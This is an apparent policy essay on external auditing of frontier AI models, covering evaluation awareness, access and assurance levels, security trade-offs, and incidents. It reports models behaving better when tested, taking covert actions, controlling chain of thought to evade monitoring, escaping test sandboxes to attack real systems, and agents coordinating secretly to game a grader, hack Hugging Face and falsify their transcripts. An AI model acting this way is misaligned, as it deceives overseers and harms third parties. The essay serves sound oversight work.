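Some of the worst behaviour is also rare, so finding it takes many attempts. Suppose a model working as an agent sabotages its task once in every 10,000 runs. If *p* is the chance of sabotage in one run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This reaches 95% when *n* is roughly 3/*p*, which is about 30,000 runs in this example.

If each run takes an hour and the auditor can keep 50 going around the clock, five days allow 6,000 runs and a 45% chance of seeing the sabotage. All 30,000 runs would take 25 days. An auditor who sees nothing in five days can conclude with 95% confidence only that sabotage happens in fewer than about one run in 2,000. If customers run the product a million times a day, there could still be almost 500 acts of sabotage daily.

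The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the auditor notices the sabotage whenever it happens. Nobody can read 30,000 hour-long transcripts, so software has to sort them. If that software catches four cases in five, the auditor needs about 37,500 runs. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the runs are independent.

With enough computing power for 250 runs at a time, the auditor could finish in five days, so a developer that limits how fast outsiders can query a model may restrict them as much as one that gives them less time. But people also need time to design tests, build the software around them and repeat the ones that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't do this. The EU code's 20 business days come to about four calendar weeks, enough for the 30,000 runs if they continue through weekends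 and the test is ready on the first day. Long evaluations delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version on sale is no longer the one the auditor tested.

### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. If it does, more runs or more days of testing will not reveal how it behaves the rest of the time.

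Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether this happens with OpenAI's model o3. They counted covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. When they removed passages about being tested from o3's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning but kept the task the same, this is good evidence that awareness of being tested affected the behaviour. The figures come from one model in scenarios designed to elicit covert actions, so they don't measure how often such actions occur in everyday use. The experiment would not have been possible through an ordinary API, because customers can't rewrite a model's reasoning halfway through.

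A model can also recognise that it is being tested without saying so. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes taking simulated conversations it had used to look for bad behaviour and removing those that openly mentioned testing. It then read the model's activations in the rest with an "activation verbaliser", a second model that turns activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic trains the verbaliser alongside another model that tries to reconstruct the activations from the description, so descriptions that preserve more information score better.

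Some form of awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns. Apollo Research, citing the same analysis, puts unspoken awareness at 6.5% and spoken awareness at 0.8%, which leaves about 0.3% where both methods detected it. Someone reading only the text would have missed most of it. For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its staff's real coding sessions and found unspoken awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. This makes it less likely that the verbaliser reports awareness of testing regardless of what it is given, although the coding sessions were also less dramatic than the simulated conversations.

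These numbers are uncertain, since another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, more than all the clear cases together. Anthropic also built a probe for awareness, but its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. Recognising a test also doesn't mean that the model passes because of it. In one conversation, Mythos Preview refused a user's request to arrange the purchase of weapons-grade uranium, which would presumably be right whether or not it was a test. The model cited the dangers of nuclear proliferation as its reason, while the verbaliser described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

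To measure how much the model's awareness of being tested mattered, Anthropic suppressed it in an earlier version of the model. The researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts that differed in whether someone was testing the model, then shifted its activations in the opposite direction to that difference as it worked. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly in the form of helping users with harmful requests. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the older Claude Opus 4.6 did normally. Awareness therefore probably made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it was, but there was no sign that the model would behave drastically differently without it.

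The problem has continued in later models. Anthropic found significantly more spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. It also found significant rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5, not all of it spoken.

Researchers outside the companies have shown how easy it is to mismeasure a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 models with published weights to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.71, and humans score 0.82. When the researchers used prompts in which some tests looked like casual chat and some real requests looked like exam questions, the best score fell to 0.62, and several models dropped to the level of guessing. The models had been recognising the format of a test, such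 as multiple-choice answers, without recognising its purpose.

The effect on behaviour did not follow a simple pattern either. Across 35 models, a statement that a grader would assess the response reduced compliance with harmful requests by about 5 percentage points on average, and a statement that the situation was real reduced it by about 6. A model that behaves better whenever it thinks a human might care about the result is less worrying than one that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score can be used as a measure of safety.

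Probes can also be misled by format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in six models, even though the models almost never mentioned being tested. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats. According to earlier work that Nayan and colleagues cite, a probe trained on that contrast tends to learn the format of the prompt. But format didn't fully explain the result, because the models mentioned being tested more often when the researchers strengthened the pattern that the probe had found.

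Apollo Research advises evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. The evidence does not establish this, but assuming it is a sensible precaution. In the o3 and Mythos Preview experiments, researchers changed the models' awareness and measured the effect, which is the best argument for deeper access here. An outside auditor who cannot make such changes has no good way to find out why a model behaves well.

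### The same access for outsiders

Only Anthropic could run the experiments on Mythos Preview, so outsiders have to take the results on trust. As a general remedy, Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer shows that the access is unnecessary or that something else would work as well. If the developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, for example, outsiders should be able to test the model in that state. Apollo Research also wants outside evaluators to have, at minimum, access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, reduced-safeguard models and activations, regardless of what the developer's own evaluators used.

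The proposal avoids much of the argument about what access is "appropriate", because the developer has already decided that the access was useful and built the tools for it. The proposal also shifts the burden of proof onto the developer, which knows more about its own systems.

Apollo Research earns its income from this kind of testing and wrote the proposal with AVERI, which campaigns for audits, so both would gain if it were adopted. The proposal also faces substantial objections. A developer may fairly worry more about leaks from outsiders who work for several of its competitors than about leaks from its own employees. A rule of equal access could also discourage developers from testing thoroughly. The rule would not require a company to let outsiders examine its model's activations if it had never done so itself, and a company thinking of building a new internal tool would know that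 it might have to share it. The fixed minimum addresses part of this problem. Equal access to the model also does not give outsiders equal time or knowledge, because the company's staff may have worked with the model for months before the outsiders arrive.

### Two scales that measure different things

There are two proposed shorthands for all this. Charnock and colleagues use Access Levels (AL) to describe what an evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues use AI Assurance Levels (AAL) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

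| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, reduced-safeguard versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, filter responses | Full activations, gradients and raw word scores; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets; direct access to filters |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded; subjects of safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents; how the developer selected them |
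| Set-up in use | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Settings for tools, data connections and word choice | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal tests | The developer's assertions | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

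Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They match the levels to three phrases in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation, as the code doesn't mention levels. AL1 is already fairly demanding, because a week with a model is too short to meet it, however deep the access. Charnock and colleagues think every frontier developer could provide AL2. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

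| | Typical length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled testing to find; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access to key systems, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
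| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, power to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Rigged monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

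Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as checking an arms-control-style agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

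AL3 and AAL-3 are easy to confuse because their numbering is similar. An AL3 evaluation covers one model and can take five or six weeks, whereas AAL-3 covers the whole company and takes years. A team that gets everything on the AL3 list for a company's flagship model could be right that the model is safe but still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this could happen, which they call abstraction errors.

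- The company may run other models, such as a research version that only staff use or a version with looser safeguards for one customer.
- It may change a filter or connect a new tool the day after the team leaves, which can change the risk even if the weights stay the same.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do damage as one component of an agent that carries out long tasks.
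- The public API may be well protected while the servers that store the weights are not.

More access to gradients would not help with any of these. The auditors would need a list of the company's models, some way to monitor changes, and records of how the company uses its computers. A large secret training run would show up in those records as unaccounted-for computing time. The auditors would also need enough independence to report what they found. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would not let the audited company pay its auditors. Shallow access to the model can be enough for a narrow conclusion. To confirm that a company followed its release procedure for one model, an auditor mainly needs access to the decision records and the people who signed them.

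Both scales rest on expert judgement, and neither paper measures how often evaluators at a given level reach the wrong conclusion. For now, a high number shows that the auditor had more opportunity to find problems, not that the auditor was good at finding them.

### When anyone can have the weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Everyone therefore has white-box access, without a contract, a deadline or legal review of the draft by the company. This makes open-weight models the hardest case for the idea that depth of access is what matters. Nayan and colleagues ran eight experiments on models from seven families without asking the developers for special access, and others can repeat the work on the same weights years from now. For studying how a model behaves, this is better access than most auditors of closed models get.

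A model's weights contain no readable record of how the developer made them. In Casper and colleagues' list of what each kind of access makes possible, white-box access allows every kind of attack and internal inspection but no check of the training data or methods. A researcher can show that an open model contains information on how to make a nerve agent, but would need the company's files to learn whether the developer tried to filter that information out or tested for it before release. The researcher would also need those files to learn about the company's other models. Its own chatbot may run the published weights behind filters and instructions that nobody outside the company has seen, or it may run a different version.

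Developers can publish checkpoints from earlier stages of training as well as the final weights, as they did for the Olmo models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses these checkpoints to show that the models already distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones internally at the base-model stage, before any training as an assistant. Later training stabilised this pattern. With only the finished model, the researchers could not have told when the pattern arose and might have attributed it to the wrong stage.

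None of this research would count as an audit under Brundage and colleagues' definition, because it relies entirely on public information. Someone auditing the developer of an open-weight model would start with a great technical advantage, but would still have to ask the company for its training records, its internal test results and an interview with the person who approved the release.

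## Why developers limit access and which safeguards answer their concerns

The developer of a closed model could let auditors do almost everything that researchers do with an open-weight one, but most developers allow far less. They worry that someone will steal the weights, reconstruct their trade secrets, leak access or misuse a version with reduced safeguards. Outside testing also takes staff time, can delay a release and may produce embarrassing results.

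Stolen weights and misused models are security concerns, because they could harm people outside the company. Staff time, delays and bad publicity are commercial concerns. Trade secrets are mainly a commercial concern too, although governments treat some as matters of national security. A leak can be a security concern or a commercial one, depending on what gets out.

### Weights, secrets and leaks

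Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. The clearest case of outside access leading to a leak is LLaMA, an early model that Meta distributed to approved researchers in February 2023. The full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) blame human and technical errors and poor protection in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. But Meta had given the researchers the weights, so the case is weak evidence against access that keeps them on the developer's computers. None of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues list involves an evaluator stealing the weights of a closed model.

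A competitor can also imitate a model by training its own model on the original's outputs, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek allegedly used OpenAI's ordinary API, so denying access to auditors would not have prevented it.

Trade secrets include the model's design, the choice of training data and the training methods. The best evidence that people try to steal them comes from inside the companies. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over information about the computing systems Google uses to train AI, and OpenAI restricts its most valuable algorithmic secrets to staff who need them. Auditors also add some risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and that one who works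 for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them.

Outsiders can also lose control of their access without anybody copying the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group had used Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had taken from another company to guess the model's location. The members had reportedly not used the model for attacks, but they still had access when the story came out.

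Evaluators hold credentials similar to those of the contractor, who was not an auditor, and could lose them in similar ways. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. A team of ten evaluators would add little to that number, but it would matter more for a model that nobody outside the developer has used yet.

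### Models with fewer safeguards

The best evidence for caution comes from cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. In six runs, Claude models reached the internet from or through a test environment run by Irregular, an evaluation company, and broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

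In one run, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment because the fictional target happened to share the site's name.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar accident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had switched off some safety filters and deliberately given the models internet access to see what they could do under permissive conditions. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm. The tests began on July 25. The institute noticed the activity on July 28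 and contained it within about an hour. It then disabled access to the models for all users, Out-Law reports.

In these accidents the evaluators meant no harm and the models did the damage, whereas Charnock and colleagues describe a malicious evaluator using an unguarded model to carry out a cyberattack. Such accidents can also happen without outsiders, as when the models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own test environment. Excluding outside evaluators would therefore leave much of the danger in place, but every additional test site is another place where someone can misconfigure a network.

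The accidents are a better argument for security standards than for refusing access. Anthropic says that evaluators' systems need the same stronger monitoring and protection as its own, and Irregular is preparing a white paper on running such tests securely. OpenAI promised to review how it handles requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. The review could lead to safer tests or only to fewer approvals.

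### Time, delay and embarrassment

An outside evaluation takes up the time of the engineers who set up the access, answer questions and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may have few people with the right experience, and that they may be busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the parties don't negotiate every contract from scratch. They don't measure the burden, so it is hard to tell how far it justifies the short evaluations that developers now allow.

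A company that delays a model's release for a month of testing may lose customers to competitors that don't wait. This is a real reason to resist voluntary testing, but a much weaker objection to a law that makes every developer wait.

Companies rarely say they refuse access to avoid bad publicity, so the evidence for this motive is indirect, and some of it comes from their contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints contract excerpts that require evaluators to get written approval before publishing. The excerpts class both the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's own findings about unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. A version with reduced safeguards may never be released, so findings about it could remain confidential even after the public version launches.

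OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. But the excerpts don't limit it to those two grounds for refusal, so an evaluator who signs has to trust it not to use others. A developer can protect a secret by asking for specific redactions, while a general right of approval also lets it protect its reputation.

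### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to match kinds of access to security risks. They consulted 39 experts, mainly in three online workshops from October to December 2025. Workshop participants included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project. The researchers excluded open-weight models and access by government regulators and law enforcement.

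The study has seven risk categories: model theft, reconstruction of capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. It treats real-world attacks using the model as a possible outcome of these. Its summary counts six types of access, although the matrix has eight rows, partly because it lists training data and evaluation results separately. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, a medium rating that it helps substantially, and a low rating that it contributes indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this:

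| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Bypassing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Altering internals | Medium | – | High | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Evaluation results | – | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues judge that the ability to alter a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access overall, and that queries and evaluation results are the least dangerous. They find some risk in every type, and stolen credentials or access left open too long increase the risk of all of them.

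The ratings show how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and most of their examples come from outside third-party evaluation. The matrix also doesn't separate the risk an auditor adds from the risk that already exists. Queries score high for bypassing safeguards, but every paying customer can send them. Google supported the study, which is a reason to check whether it exaggerates the danger of letting outsiders in. The study's recommendations give little sign of that, since they oppose blanket restrictions and favor matching the protection to the risk.

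### What the safeguards can do

Most of the safeguards are standard computer security practices. They address different concerns, and only secure enclaves are seriously limited by the size of frontier models.

| Safeguard | Main concern it meets | Main cost | Does it work at frontier scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface | Theft of weights | Building tools for deeper tests | Yes for queries; less proven for internals |
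| On-site review room | Leaks of documents | Travel, supervision, slower work | Yes, for documents |
| Secure enclave | Theft of weights; exposure of the auditor's tests | Slower computing, difficult set-up | Not yet shown |
| Logging | Misuse and leaks | Staff or software to read the logs | Yes, if someone reads them |
| Time limits | Lingering access | Almost nothing, unless they cut the audit short | Yes |
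| Vetted staff | Theft or misuse by insiders | Delay; fewer eligible evaluators | Yes, but qualified people are scarce |
| Nondisclosure terms | Leaks of trade secrets | Legal work; findings may stay hidden | Yes, as a deterrent |

With a controlled interface, the evaluator sends instructions to a model on the developer's servers and gets back only the results. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the interface releases at most 10 gigabytes a day, copying that much data would take 100 days, which gives the developer plenty of time to notice. An evaluator who used gradients or activations cleverly might recover parts of the model from less data, so limiting how much data the interface releases doesn't eliminate the risk of copying.

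The same limits do little to protect a trade secret. A description of a better training method may fit on one page, and an evaluator can remember it without copying anything. Companies therefore rely on review rooms, vetting and contracts to protect documents. For example, an evaluator might read the unredacted files on the company's premises and take away only notes that the company has checked.

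A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where the hardware hides data even from the machine's operator. It could hide the weights from the auditor and the auditor's test questions from the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this on advanced Nvidia chips, but only with small, non-production models. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves need to become more efficient at large computations, and that all parties must still be online at the same time. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes combining enclaves with controls on what data can leave and a standard interface that returns measurements of the model's internals but not the weights. If this works at full scale, developers will lose much of the security argument against white-box audits.

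Logs only help if someone reviews them. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, but the company didn't find them until late July, when it reviewed its transcripts. A developer that records every query can also learn the auditor's test questions, and Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can't watch. One compromise is to log what leaves the system and how much computing the auditor uses, and to keep the questions sealed unless someone suspects misuse.

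Vetting would be cheaper if each evaluator went through it once instead of once per developer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends that national authorities accredit evaluators. Accreditation would also make it harder for a developer to reject a critical evaluator on vague security grounds, though it would give governments some power over who may examine AI companies.

### How other professions keep secrets

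Financial auditors read contracts, payrolls and unpublished results, and companies rarely claim that the need to protect this information makes an audit impossible. Auditors must keep what they read confidential and can lose their licences for serious misconduct, but a listed company can't stop its auditor's opinion from reaching shareholders. AI evaluators also have a duty of confidentiality, under their contracts, but they have no comparable right to publish their conclusions.

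Companies discussing a merger sometimes share secrets with a direct competitor. Brundage and colleagues describe how they use "clean teams", whose members see the confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could give their own side an unfair advantage. An AI evaluator could adopt a similar rule that, for a fixed period, bars anyone who has studied one developer's training methods from advising another on training. The drawback is that the field has so few experts, and the rule would limit the work they could do.

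Many states have an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency called the Additional Protocol. It lets a state ask nuclear inspectors for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets and information that could spread weapons technology. But these arrangements can't stop the agency from doing the checks it needs to confirm that the state has no undeclared nuclear material. In AI, the developer usually decides how much secrecy it needs, and the auditor works with whatever access remains.

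The comparisons with financial audits and nuclear inspections are limited because stolen model weights would be both dangerous and easy to copy. A thief can't use a company's accounts to attack hospitals, and an inspector can't copy a centrifuge like a file. AI auditors therefore need stronger technical controls than accountants do.

### Where the conflict is real

Security and scrutiny barely conflict when auditors only query a model that is already on sale. Auditors need higher usage limits and protection from account bans. Providing these takes money and attention, but gives a thief little beyond what an ordinary subscription already provides.

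Developers' concerns about sharing decision records and internal test results are also mostly about cost and embarrassment. Some files, such as lists of working ways around a safeguard, are dangerous in themselves, but an auditor can read them on site. The raw chain of thought is more commercially sensitive, because competitors could use it for distillation. Even so, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided it for their most capable internal models, along with a wide range of other non-public information. All four apparently judged that they could manage the risk.

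Developers make the security argument most often against white-box access, and it is only partly right. An auditor can inspect activations or calculate gradients through an interface, and most of the difficulty is in building it. Auditors can fine-tune a separate copy of the model, where they can't tamper with the product. Few audit questions require the auditor to take the weights away. Doing so would create a serious conflict between access and security, because a developer can't recall the weights after they leak.

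Auditors test models with reduced safeguards to find out how much harm the models could do, so a mistake during a test can cause some of that harm. More realistic tests increase this risk. For example, a hacking test with live internet access shows more about what an attacker could achieve, but it also puts real companies within the model's reach. Better engineering can reduce this conflict but not eliminate it. Developers therefore have good reason to require strict isolation and live monitoring for these tests, and to stop a test when either fails.

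Training methods are the hardest commercial information to protect, because an auditor who needs to understand them to judge a safety claim will still know them after their access ends. The developer has to rely on professional rules and the threat of penalties, as companies already do with their accountants and with employees who leave for a competitor.

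## What independent evaluators and researchers have been given and refused

Developers have shown outside evaluators raw chains of thought, given them access to models with fewer safeguards and, after one serious incident, let them work at company offices for six days. They have been more restrictive about evaluators' time and freedom to publish. Most details come from the developers' own system cards, so the public record mainly covers access that companies chose to announce.

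### Five developers compared

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest recent account, naming five outside testers and summarising what each found. Other announcements give much less detail. Google's launch post for Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, covered its outside testers in one sentence. The last two rows of the table come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan runs on each new release.

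| Developer and model | Outside testers | Before or after release | Time allowed | Chain of thought or reduced safeguards | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research, UK AISI, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan | Before | Three days for Apollo; undisclosed for the rest | Chain of thought for Apollo (two days) and UK AISI; reduced safeguards for SecureBio | OpenAI |
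| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | METR | Before | Not in the card's summary | Not in the card's summary | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others | Before | Undisclosed at launch | Undisclosed at launch | Google |
| Meta, Muse Spark (April 2026) | Apollo Research | Before, on a near-final version | Undisclosed at launch | Chain of thought, apparently | Meta |
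| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Neon (November 2026) | Gray Swan | After | Up to Gray Swan | Undisclosed | Gray Swan |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 (2026) | Gray Swan | After | Up to Gray Swan | Undisclosed | Gray Swan |

xAI appears only because of a test that didn't need its permission. It may have allowed outside tests that nobody has announced. But it was also absent from METR's pilot in early 2026, which the other four developers joined.

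A single company can also give evaluators different access to the same model. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw chain of thought and to a version without the usual safety restrictions. Apollo Research had no access to Sol's chain of thought. As a result, when Apollo later measured how often GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested, it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5, which weakened the assessment.

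UK AISI found that Astra had become much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which could help it evade monitoring. Lack of time also prevented the institute from completing the tests that would have shown whether Astra does this while working as an agent. OpenAI relies partly on such monitoring to catch misbehaviour, so this was one of the more useful things an outsider could have checked.

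Outside testing periods were sometimes longer in the past. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that outside experts began testing GPT-4o about two and a half months before its May 2024 launch. Many people probed successive versions in that programme, so it isn't directly comparable with Apollo's three days. miclchen also warns that many developers disclose no duration, and that access "7 days before launch" doesn't mean the evaluator had seven days to work.

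### Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic gave Apollo Research and UK AISI access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system card, report that both had less than a week.

Apollo found that the model deceived less than its predecessors, but also that it mentioned the possibility of a test in 58% of scenarios, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo couldn't rule out that the good behaviour was partly a result of this awareness. To find out, it would have needed to design new scenarios that the model didn't recognise as tests, which takes longer than a week, or to suppress the awareness inside the model and watch what changed, which requires white-box access. Anthropic, which had that access, ran the second kind of experiment itself and found that misbehaviour rose somewhat.

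A week is well short of the EU code's 20 business days, but it may not be a breach, because one of the code's exemptions could have applied. Anthropic also disclosed the short period, which many developers don't do.

A decent argument for short tests is that evaluators want to test the final model, which exists only briefly before launch. A month with an earlier version may produce careful findings about a model nobody will use. Evaluators can also prepare their tests in advance and run them quickly. In its three days with GPT-6 Astra, Apollo compared 10,000 ordinary runs of one task with 20,000 control runs, and found that the model falsified data in 0.17% of the ordinary runs and none of the control runs.

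But fast computers don't help when an evaluator has to invent a new test. Early in 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because the model mentioned being tested so often that useful experiments would have taken too long to build. Astra's rate of mentioning tests was 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, and OpenAI published that conclusion.

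### Six days inside OpenAI

The most extensive outside inquiry into a single AI incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. They agreed to two days at first, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they complained in draft reports about gaps in the data.

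The main evidence they received was a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the raw chain of thought. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material, and switched off the filters that had blocked their questions about hacking. METR took no other payment.

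The extra visits kept the team from publishing a mistake about a central term. For the first two, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which a simple search had matched to the message board. The team then discovered that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in the agents' project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

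#### What METR concluded

OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

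OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they shared a store of software packages. One agent noticed traces of others there and began leaving messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they did not use this method because they expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how the grader worked, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it.

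OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include the check the agents had anticipated, so according to METR, the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway to help the group. Some also learned to falsify their own transcripts, recording one command while running another. The team found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

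#### What METR could not see

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that was never meant for the public. The investigators couldn't query this model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset.

The agreed scope also excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using during training since May, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The team couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR's proposal for investigating such incidents includes tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs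 and could take weeks or months. Under that proposal, the six days at OpenAI would count as a quick first inquiry.

Another weakness was that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read many of the transcripts, because they ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

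#### Who could change the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a high-level account of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased the rest. It removed details of how the internal model was trained. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, which led the investigators to make some changes. OpenAI had no general veto over the conclusions, and the investigators state at the start of the report that nothing they consider important is missing, apart from the redactions they point out.

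A footnote in METR's report is probably the best evidence of how voluntary access affects an evaluator. METR writes that it was aware of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. METR took no fee, yet it describes the same pressure that critics of paid auditors worry about. Some of those critics want AI incidents handled like plane crashes in the United States, which a federal board investigates without letting the airline choose the questions.

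### Control over publication

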